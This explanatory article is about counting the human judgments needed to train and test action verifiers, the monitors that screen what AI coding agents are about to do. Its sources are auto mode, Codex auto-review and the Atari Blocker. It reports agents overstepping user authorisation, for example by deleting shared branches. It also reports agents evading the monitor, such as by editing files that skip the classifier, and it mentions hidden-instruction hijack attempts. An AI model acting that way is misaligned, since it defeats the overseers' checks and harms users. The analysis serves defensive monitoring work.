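# How many human judgments it takes to train a trustworthy action verifier

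## What an action verifier does and what it needs from people

An action verifier is a model that judges what an AI agent is about to do and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages or clicking through web pages. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few delete the wrong thing, publish something private or change a system that other people depend on. A verifier is meant to stop those without delaying the rest. Programmers already use verifiers widely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have used one by default on individual and team plans since August 2026.

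Checking an action before it runs can prevent failures that checks on its results might miss. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that automated tests pass if they don't cover the part that broke, and that no person can audit every action of a fast agent. The paper distinguishes clean failures, where a bad action never takes effect, from silent failures, where an action takes effect but its result differs from the intended one. A check before execution turns some silent failures into clean ones. The paper discusses fixed, deterministic checks, but the same reasoning applies to verifiers that learn. Unlike fixed checks, these verifiers need examples of what people consider harmful. Human judgments take time and money to collect, so anyone who builds a verifier has to ask how many it needs.

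### One action, step by step

A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches." In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. Local branches are stored on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a shared server, where colleagues may still be using them. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the ones that look old, and proposes a command that would delete every match. The case comes from Anthropic's internal incident log, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a verifier should handle it.

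It is fairly easy to work out what the command would do. It would delete shared branches, and the agent could not restore them. It is harder to decide whether the user authorised that, since the request mentioned old branches, which could include remote ones. Anthropic still wants the command blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A loosely worded approval is not enough either. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. If the user says only "you can force-push", the block stays in place, because the user must also name the branch.

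The same command would be harmless if the user had asked to delete exactly those remote branches. A verdict therefore depends on both the action and the conversation that led to it, and a person has to read both before giving one. One person's verdict on one action is a judgment, or label. It can help train the verifier or test it.

Some judgments take much more work than others. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 4,939 actions that an agent might take on 193 websites, such as posting a review or deleting an account. Their annotators went through extensive training and a qualification test, and had up to an hour to explore each site. If the consequences of a click were unclear, an annotator could click, see what happened and revise the label. Three reviewers then inspected the data.

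Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 actions a coding agent's verifier checks is harmful, and that a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action. Judging 100,000 actions would take 833 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks, and only 100 of those actions would be harmful.

The base rate is the share of harmful actions among those that reach the verifier, assumed here to be 0.1%. It depends heavily on which actions are sent for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a command can access, and were not reviewed. The verifier reviewed the other 720 and denied 7, which is 0.07% of all actions and about 1% of those reviewed. The assumed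 base rate is between these two figures, closer to the lower.

Some of the denied actions may have been harmless, though. A verifier that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200 would have made three or four of those seven denials by mistake. It might also have approved some harmful actions. To find out, somebody would have to judge all 713 approved actions, which would take about six hours at 30 seconds each. The snapshot makes a base rate of 1 in 1,000 look reasonable for a coding agent, but it can't provide a more precise estimate.

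### Two kinds of error

A verifier can go wrong by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it allows. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. At a base rate of 0.1%, the miss rate and the false alarm rate have very different denominators, because 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones.

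The table shows three invented verifiers at work on these 100,000 actions. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

| Verifier | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks everything | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
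| Makes some errors of both kinds | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 | 99.0% | 10% | 1% |

A verifier that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every harmful action. The verifier in the bottom row stops 90 of the 100 harmful actions but has lower accuracy. Google's teaching material on machine learning describes the same problem with a model that never predicts a class making up 1% of cases, which scores 99% accuracy and is useless.

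A short formula shows where the trouble comes from. The share of wrong verdicts equals

base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate.

When the base rate of harm is 0.001, a verifier that misses every harmful action is only a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than one that catches them all, given the same false alarm rate. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on false alarms. A builder who wants to know whether a verifier is safe has to look at the miss rate separately, and that can only be measured on harmful actions.

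False alarms matter too. *Look Before You Leap* calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier in the bottom row blocks 1,089 actions, of which only about one in twelve is harmful. Users who see that many mistaken blocks may well switch the verifier off.

The balance between a verifier's false alarms and misses depends on its decision threshold. Many verifiers score how likely or how serious the harm from an action is, for instance between 0 and 1, and block any action that scores above the threshold. If the branch deletion scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.9 lets it run. Raising the threshold therefore means fewer false alarms and more misses. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against using 0.5 when one class is rare or one kind of error is worse than the other, and both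 conditions apply to a verifier.

Thresholds also take other forms. Zheng and colleagues sort web actions into safe, low-risk and high-risk, and let the user decide whether the agent should pause at low risk or only at high risk. For a language model that answers only yes or no, the wording of its instructions sets the threshold. Telling it to "err on the side of blocking", as Anthropic does in a quick first check, works like lowering the threshold. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better verifier, and training on better human judgments is one way to build it.

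A verifier can also leave an action undecided. *SafeHarness* (2026), a design for securing agents, uses two thresholds to identify uncertain cases. Fixed rules give each action a risk score, such as 0.95 for a command that drops a database. Actions below the lower threshold run at once, those at or above the upper threshold are blocked, and those in between go to a language model that examines them in context. If the uncertain cases go to a person instead, the verifier abstains, and each abstention requires another human judgment while the agent waits. Referring 1% of 100,000 actions to people would take more than eight hours of their time.

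### Judgments for training and judgments for testing

A builder needs human judgments both to train the verifier and to test it. The test judgments must cover actions the verifier did not train on, because a model can do well on its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. The number of training judgments needed depends on how hard it is to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The number of test judgments depends on how low a miss rate the builder wants to demonstrate, and with how much confidence. A verifier may be excellent after a thousand training judgments, but the builder can't know that without enough test judgments.

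Testing a verifier can easily take more labels than training it. To measure how their verifier handles unfamiliar cases, Zheng and colleagues set aside separate test sets for rarely visited websites, unseen subject areas, unseen websites in familiar areas, and unseen actions on familiar websites. Together these hold 2,957 of the 4,939 labelled actions, which leaves about 2,000 for training. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) observe in *Active Testing* that research on reducing the number of labels mostly ignores the cost of test labels and assumes large test sets, although a test label costs as much as a training label.

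Saving labels usually means choosing examples carefully instead of drawing them at random. Take a program that has to sort messages about baseball from messages about hockey. In passive learning, a person labels messages drawn at random. In active learning, the program selects messages from the unlabelled pile, for instance those it classifies with the least confidence, and a person labels only those. A person might need to label a message about ticket prices, but not one full of pitchers and home runs.

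*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) compares the two methods on this task, using 2,000 posts from internet discussion groups. After 30 labels, the program sorted 81% of posts correctly when it chose its own questions and 73% when the questions were random. On an artificial set of 400 points in two groups, labeling 30 chosen points gave 90% accuracy, and labeling 30 random points gave 70%. Most of the random points were far from the border between the groups, so their labels did little to locate it.

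Both collections were split evenly between harmful and harmless actions, which makes both methods look better than they would if harmful actions were rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a random draw of 30 has a 97% chance of containing no harmful actions. A verifier trained without any harmful examples can't locate the boundary between harmful and harmless actions, so it can't select actions near that boundary for people to judge.

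Carefully choosing which actions people judge also helps less in testing a verifier than in training it, and can make the test results misleading. If a tester picks the actions the verifier is least sure about, the verifier will look worse than it is, because those actions are harder than average. Kossen and colleagues judge this bias far more harmful in testing than in training. Suppose a verifier errs on 20% of 100 hard actions and 1% of 900 easy ones, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. A tester who judges 50 hard and 50 easy actions can expect to find an error rate of 10.5%.

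The tester can correct for this by weighting the results. In this example, counting the hard actions as a tenth of the total and the easy ones as nine tenths brings the estimate back to 2.9%. Kossen and colleagues use a more general version. They pick each example at random but give a higher probability to examples that promise to be informative. An example that was more likely to be picked than under a plain random draw then counts for less in the result. If the probabilities are well chosen, the estimate is unbiased and varies less than one from the same number of randomly chosen labels. So active selection can save test judgments too, provided that the tester records the probabilities and corrects for them.

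People produce some labels just by using software. Settles mentions the spam flag that people set on unwanted mail, and users of a coding agent produce similar labels when they approve or refuse commands by hand. But Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. A reflexive approval is weak evidence that the action was harmless.

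### Three ways to build a verifier

How many training judgments a verifier needs also depends on what it starts from. A classifier trained from scratch learns everything about harm from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method for filters that screen text. Developers collect thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier, which never receives the policy, has to infer it from the labels. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain them when the policy changes.

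Another way is to take a language model that can already handle text and code and fine-tune it, or train it further, on judgments about actions. The model has already learned much of what the verifier needs, such as what deleting an account means. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on their labels, 2,000 at most, the share of high-risk actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%. They still considered the remaining 24% miss rate too high for use where much is at stake.

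The third way is to give a language model written rules and no further training. Codex's verifier works this way. Its rules are in a text file, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains how a company or a single user can adapt them. One sentence saying that a request to clean up branches does not authorise a batch deletion may replace many labelled examples. OpenAI recommends written rules where harms change quickly or examples are scarce. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but it compared them on messages and other content, and the results may differ for agent actions.

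A verifier that uses written rules still needs human judgments. OpenAI trained its internal rule-reading model by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts, so the model depended on human judgments before anyone wrote rules for a particular product. Such a verifier also needs as many test judgments as any other, because a model can misapply even a clear rule.

Someone building a verifier must first set the error target, because it determines how many test judgments are needed. The next task is to find enough harmful actions to learn from, which is hard because they are so rare. Only after that is it worth choosing which actions to ask about. Learning theory limits how many judgments this choice can save, and experiments with classifiers and with reward models (models trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs) show how many it saves in practice. The builder must also decide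 whether people or other models will judge the actions and, once the verifier is in use, how often to collect new judgments as the agent and its tasks change.

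## Setting the error target and counting the test judgments

The easiest way to choose a target for the miss rate is to count the harmful actions that would get through. If a coding agent proposes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful, a verifier with a 5% miss rate lets five run and one with a 1% miss rate lets one run. How many a builder can accept depends on what those actions destroy, since losing five branches is much less serious than losing five customer databases. Showing that the verifier meets the target takes more human judgments as the target gets stricter.

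### How many harmful examples a test needs

Suppose the target is a miss rate below 5%. The tester collects n harmful actions that the verifier has not seen before, and passes the verifier only if it blocks them all. A verifier with miss rate p blocks each one with probability 1 − p, so it blocks all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a verifier that falls short of the target to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which means that

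(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that works is 59 for p = 5%, 299 for p = 1%, and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers (60, 300 and 3,000), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

Testers call this 95% confidence. It means that a verifier with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a verifier that passed has a 95% chance of being good, since that chance also depends on how many of the tested verifiers are bad.

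A good verifier can easily fail the zero-miss rule. One with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the target, has a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 59 actions and failing. To pass 95% of the time, a verifier would need a true miss rate below 0.09%. A tester can allow a few misses, but then needs more examples to keep the same confidence. The table gives the numbers for a 5% target, along with the judgments and hours needed to find the harmful examples by random sampling. It assumes, as before, that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and that a judgment takes 30 seconds.

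| Misses allowed | Harmful examples needed | Judgments to find them | Hours | Chance that a verifier with a 2% miss rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59,000 | 490 | 70% |
| 1 | 93 | 93,000 | 775 | 56% |
| 2 | 124 | 124,000 | 1,030 | 45% |
| 5 | 208 | 208,000 | 1,730 | 24% |

The smallest of these tests takes one person about 12 working weeks. A 1% target with no misses allowed takes about 2,500 hours, and a 0.1% target takes 25,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work. These figures assume that people never make mistakes. If a person mislabeled 1 in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful, half the actions in the test set would be harmless.

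Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far fewer judgments than measuring the miss rate, because almost every action a person judges is harmless. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall to a given precision is inversely proportional to the base rate. Estimating a miss rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes around 456 harmful examples, and so about 456,000 judgments in the running example.

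### One verifier, several miss rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests of auto mode, the verifier in Claude Code. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, or about 40 blocks, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. With that many actions, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.3% to 0.5%. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they would include only about ten harmful actions, too few to measure a miss rate.

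Anthropic therefore collected harmful actions separately. It found 52 real cases of what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it.

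Auto mode missed 17% of these actions, or about 9 of the 52. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one harmful action in 12 to nearly one in three. Even if auto mode had caught all 52, the test couldn't have shown that its miss rate was below 5%.

Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outside servers, many of them disguised. Auto mode missed 5.7%, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is much more precise, but it comes from invented data theft and is little help in predicting how often auto mode would miss an agent that deletes too many branches.

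Running the same test examples repeatedly does not provide as much evidence as testing new ones. In an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts, made up of 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded against three Claude models running with auto mode. If every run were independent, the zero-miss rule would put the success rate below 0.42%. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out alike, there would be only 72 independent examples, and the bound would be 4.1%. The result is also weak evidence about the verifier itself, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even without auto mode.

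An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster also held jobs with very similar names. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to act on. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (interval 74% to 87%). On branch deletions alone, it missed 17 of 22.

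Of the 115 harmful actions that auto mode missed, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier, the part of auto mode that judges actions. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review those edits through version control. In this test, the folder also held files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes deleted the job's entry from the file instead. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that reached it, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

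Claude Opus, a language model, applied the fixed rules to decide which actions were harmful. A person checked a sample of 50 actions and agreed with it on 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the result, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that Claude Opus had counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

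The 17% and the 81% are compatible, as Ji and colleagues say. A miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in a test set, so it changes with the mix. A verifier that misses 70% of ambiguous cases and 5% of blatant ones would have a miss rate of 18% on a test set where one harmful action in five is ambiguous, and 70% on a set where all of them are. A target of "below 5%" therefore means little until the builder says which harmful actions it covers and how common each kind is. The mix that the agent produces in real use is the closest to neutral, but it also takes the most work to sample.

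### Finding a good verifier and knowing that it is good

Testing can take more human judgments than training, for a reason that applies to any product. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman distinguish two counts of the labels an algorithm needs. The true label complexity is the number after which its classifier has an error of at most ε, with high probability, even if no one can confirm it. The verifiable label complexity is the number after which the algorithm can also produce a valid bound of at most ε on that error.

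In the main example, actions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the harmful ones fill a single unbroken stretch, which may be empty. Suppose the target error is 0.001 and the harmful stretch covers a tenth of the line. The learner requests labels for random actions until it finds a harmful one, which takes about ten labels. It then searches for each end of the stretch by repeatedly requesting a label for the action midway between a known harmful one and a known harmless one, which halves the gap each time. Ten halvings at each end narrow each gap about a thousandfold, so the whole search takes around 30 labels.

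Suppose that no action is harmful. A learner that initially classifies every action as harmless is correct before it requests any labels. But proving this requires ruling out a harmful stretch of width 0.001 anywhere on the line, which takes about 1,000 labels, one for each place the stretch could be. The number of labels needed to prove a classifier good can therefore grow with 1/ε, as in the zero-miss rule, even though the number needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

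Balcan and colleagues prove that active learning can eventually find a good classifier with fewer labels than passive learning for any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set is. But the learner may have no way to confirm that it has found one. In the example, once the learner has a single harmful label, it needs few more to prove that its classifier is good, because all harm is known in advance to lie in one stretch. We have no such knowledge about a coding agent's actions, which could be harmful in many small, unrelated ways, so the builder needs separate test judgments for the proof.

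The training judgments can't be reused as test judgments, even with weights that correct for how the algorithm chose them. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that such weights leave a second bias in place, because the trained verifier has adapted to those examples.

Auto mode's 52 overeager actions have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic used them to tune the classifier's first stage and compare designs, so the 17% may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is. In a cleaner later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of synthetic attacks to learn from and held back another. After Anthropic's changes, auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic's headline result, a fall in the miss rate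 from 12% to 7%, combines both sets, and Anthropic warns that it does not apply to real traffic.

### Testing with fewer judgments

Weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, can reduce the number of judgments needed here if the tester favours the actions most likely to be harmful. If the tester judges one in four actions from a group, each harmful action found there counts as four.

One way to choose the groups is to follow auto mode's two stages. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. According to Anthropic, the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, while the two stages together block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of overeager ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and adds one possible way to divide the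 judgments.

| What auto mode did | Actions | Harmful among them | Judged | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 480 | 83 | 480 | 1 |
| Flagged, then allowed | 8,100 | 10 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Allowed at once | 91,400 | 7 | 2,000 | 46 |

This plan takes about 4,500 judgments, or 37 hours, compared with 833 hours for judging everything. Misses are about 18 times as common among actions that the second stage cleared as among actions allowed at once. This fits Anthropic's finding that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A tester can look for such cases among the actions that the verifier considered dangerous but authorised by the user.

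Experiments on other rare events show that targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Marchant and Rubinstein update the sampling probabilities as labels come in, which limits the effect of a poor initial score. They tested this on seven collections, including credit card fraud and product listings from two online shops. In one set of listings, only about one pair in 1,000 described the same product. Random sampling there had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches, so it would need roughly ten times as many labels to match their accuracy. On tweets split evenly between two classes, random sampling was competitive.

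In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the cases into groups, such as those with the same predicted class, then sample more often from the cases in each group whose scores suggest an error. For a classifier that was wrong in 0.44% of 342,035 cases, their estimate of the error rate from 500 labels was about as accurate as one from 3,000 labels on randomly chosen cases.

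The gain depends on how well the scores predict the errors. On a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups removed this shortfall. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also measure the overall error rate, which is a poor measure of misses when harm is rare.

The numbers of examples given earlier hold only for a single test whose size the tester fixes in advance. A tester might instead extend the test whenever the verifier fails, going from 59 examples to 93 and allowing one miss, then to 124 and allowing two. A verifier with a miss rate of exactly 5% would then pass at one of these three points about 9% of the time, almost twice the intended risk.

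In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro describe a method that chooses which cases to label and stays valid however often the tester checks the results. They suggest using it to set the threshold of a safety classifier, among other uses. The verifier starts by blocking everything and relaxes its threshold as evidence comes in.

For each possible threshold, the tester in effect bets against the claim that it is unsafe, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows slightly after a label that shows no miss and shrinks after one that does. If the threshold really is unsafe, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can accept the threshold and stop once it does. The tester sends each action to a person with some probability, which is higher for more informative actions but never below a fixed minimum. A miss on an action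 that had a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times.

### Misses the verifier is confident about

All these methods have trouble with harmful actions that the verifier confidently classifies as harmless. In the plan based on auto mode's figures, seven such actions are among the 91,400 that the first stage allowed immediately. A random sample of 2,000 of those will usually contain none of the seven, and the tester will estimate a miss rate of about 11% when the true rate is 17%. About one time in seven, the sample will include a harmful action, which counts as 46 misses and raises the estimate to around 40%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but a single test can be far off in either direction.

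Leaving that group out would be worse. Farquhar and colleagues show what happens when some actions have no chance of selection:

expected estimate = true error − (total error on the excluded actions ÷ number of all actions).

The result leaves out errors on the excluded actions. A tester who judged only blocked and flagged actions would estimate 11%, and more judgments of the same kind would make that wrong answer look more certain. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing some of the examples completely at random, so that every action has a chance of being judged. This removes the bias, but rare harmful actions with large weights still make the estimate unstable.

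Proving that the confident group is safe also takes many judgments. If a random sample of 2,000 actions from the group contains no harmful ones, the zero-miss rule still allows a harm rate of up to 0.15%, or about 137 harmful actions among the 91,400. Showing that there are fewer than five takes about 55,000 judgments, nearly as many as the 59,000 needed for the simplest random test.

When harm is this rare, the betting method can't get below the number of labels that the zero-miss rule requires, although it needed fewer than simpler strategies did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. For a miss rate of 5% at the assumed base rate, the tester must show that fewer than 5 in 100,000 actions are both harmful and allowed. If people label every action and find no misses, the stake reaches 20 after about 60,000 labels. Lowering the minimum probability of review to one in ten forces the tester to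 bet less, because any miss could now count ten times. The stake then takes about 600,000 actions to reach 20, and people still label at least 60,000 of them.

A second model can help find confident misses. Kossen and colleagues point out that if the verifier's own scores guide the sampling, the guide "can never disagree" with the model under test. They recommend using a guide that makes different mistakes, such as a model of another type or a group of models, and retraining it as test labels arrive. They found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, can help evaluate neural networks. A builder could have a different language model score the actions that the verifier allowed, then send people the actions whose two scores differ most. This would still miss harmful actions that both models score as harmless, which only random judgments or a deliberate search for harm can uncover.

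## Finding enough harmful actions to learn from

A verifier can't learn to recognise harm without harmful examples. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a person judging actions as they come must review about 1,000 to find one, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Researchers ran into this problem in an experiment with video games, well before coding agents were common.

### A verifier for three Atari games

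In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train game-playing agents that never made a catastrophic move, even while learning. The agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, so they would normally have to make catastrophic moves to learn to avoid them. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic moves with safe ones before they took effect. The agent received a penalty each time.

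The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. They set its threshold for blocking low because missing a harmful action was worse than blocking a safe one.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person could see each one coming and prevent it with the next move, so the judgments were quick.

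The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, and none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one trained to seek catastrophes out. One set of judgments can therefore serve several agents, at least when the harm is this simple.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The agent could score more by getting caught at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably made mistakes there because the position looked different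 from others in the game, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on. Rechecking every frame at the original labelling speed would have taken over four hours. They instead reviewed episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person's label. After retraining, the death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but never reached zero. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

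### What rarity costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a short formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds to label, one in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, which comes to about four hours of labeling. So few were enough because the harm was simple, and they were common because the untrained agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If it had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock.

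The table also applies the formula to the coding agent, using the figure of 120 from Pong, which is probably too low here.

| Setting | Time per label | Observations per harmful one | Time for 120 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that already avoids catastrophes | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 2,700 hours |
| Coding agent, assumed base rate | 30 s | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
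| Coding agent that attempts harm a tenth as often | 30 s | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |

The middle factor in the formula is one divided by the base rate, so halving the rate at which an agent attempts harm doubles the number of human judgments needed to find each harmful example. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents that learn faster can therefore increase the human workload. A builder also can't avoid this work by waiting until the agent is good enough to need no verifier. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in every 100 games, because it kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were.

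Some harms are also slow to appear. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee the agent. Harms would be similarly slow to appear with a coding agent that touches a production database only at the end of long projects.

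The number of harmful examples needed depends on how varied the harm is. In Pong, all the harm was in one part of the screen. Anthropic ships auto mode with more than twenty rules about what to block, including disabling logs, running code from unknown sources and searching for passwords. If a verifier trained from scratch needed 120 examples for each of twenty rules, judging randomly chosen actions would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. That figure holds only if all twenty kinds of harm are equally common. A kind that made up 1% of all harm would appear only about once among 120 harmful actions.

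### Searching for harm instead of waiting for it

A person who wants examples of hate speech can find plenty with a simple web search, rather than reading random web pages until some turns up. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a theory of how much such searches help.

In learning theory, an oracle is whatever answers a learner's queries. Most work on active learning assumes a Label oracle, which returns the label of one example that the learner submits. Beygelzimer and colleagues add a Search oracle. The learner submits the set of all classifiers it has not ruled out, and the oracle returns an example that every one of them gets wrong, along with its correct label, or nothing if no such example exists.

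An example that all the remaining classifiers get wrong reveals a gap in the learner's overall understanding of harm, whereas one that only a single classifier gets wrong may lie near that classifier's boundary and reveal little else. If the learner starts by assuming that every action is harmless, any harmful action is an example that all the classifiers get wrong.

Finding a single harmful action by search can save many labels. In the earlier example of one harmful stretch on a line, the learner needed about ten random labels to find its first harmful action, because the stretch covered a tenth of the line. If the stretch covers a thousandth, that step takes about 1,000 random labels, all of which one successful search replaces. Locating both ends by halving then takes about 30 labels. If the stretch were ten times narrower, random labelling would need about 10,000 labels to hit it, while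 halving would need about seven more than before. With the search, the number of labels therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε, which is an exponential saving.

If harmful actions fall in several separate stretches, a search has to find an example in each one. Beygelzimer and colleagues' first algorithm starts by assuming that nothing is harmful and moves to a richer set of classifiers whenever a search finds an example the current set can't fit. For k stretches it needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 33 for 20 stretches and a target error of 0.0001. The number of labels grows faster, roughly with the cube of k, or with the square of k in an improved version.

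Searching for a harmful action usually takes longer than labeling an action, and another of their algorithms takes the ratio into account. If a search takes ten minutes and a label takes 30 seconds, the ratio is 20, and the algorithm searches after at most 20 labels.

The theory assumes an oracle that returns nothing only when there is nothing to find. A person can miss things by looking in the wrong places, so the guarantee on the final error doesn't carry over to a real verifier. The saving still applies to the kinds of harm that people think to look for.

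### What the search saves for a coding agent

Judging 120 harmful actions that somebody has already found, and as many harmless ones, takes two hours. Judging random actions until 120 harmful ones appear takes 1,000 hours, or more than eight hours for each. Searching for the harmful actions adds 20 hours if each takes ten minutes to find, but even a slower search saves time as long as a person can find or construct each one in less than eight hours.

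The harmless half hardly needs human judging, because at the assumed base rate, 120 random actions have an 89% chance of including no harmful ones. But most random actions are obviously harmless, like listing the files in a folder, so the verifier learns little from them about where harm begins. Harmless actions that closely resemble harmful ones are more useful.

Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions also inflates the verifier's scores, because only one in 1,000 actions will be harmful in actual use. If the examples are otherwise typical, the builder can correct for this by multiplying the odds of harm by 0.001/0.999. A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 9%. Without this correction, a builder who blocked every action scoring above 0.5 would block many with well under a 1% chance of being harmful.

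### Ways to find and construct harmful actions

Anthropic collected its 52 cases of real harmful actions from refused commands and incident reports. A language model can also search recorded work for them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, study safety steps that coding agents leave out, such as deleting a decrypted copy of customer records after using it. They had agents attempt 1,000 tasks and kept 5,684 usable runs, most of which contained nothing relevant to safety. A language model selected and annotated the promising runs, so two software engineers had to review only 360 candidates, half of them meant to contain no omission. The engineers independently agreed on the full list of omissions in 82% of cases, and 240 runs survived the review. Because the engineers saw only the runs the model selected, they could not catch any it overlooked.

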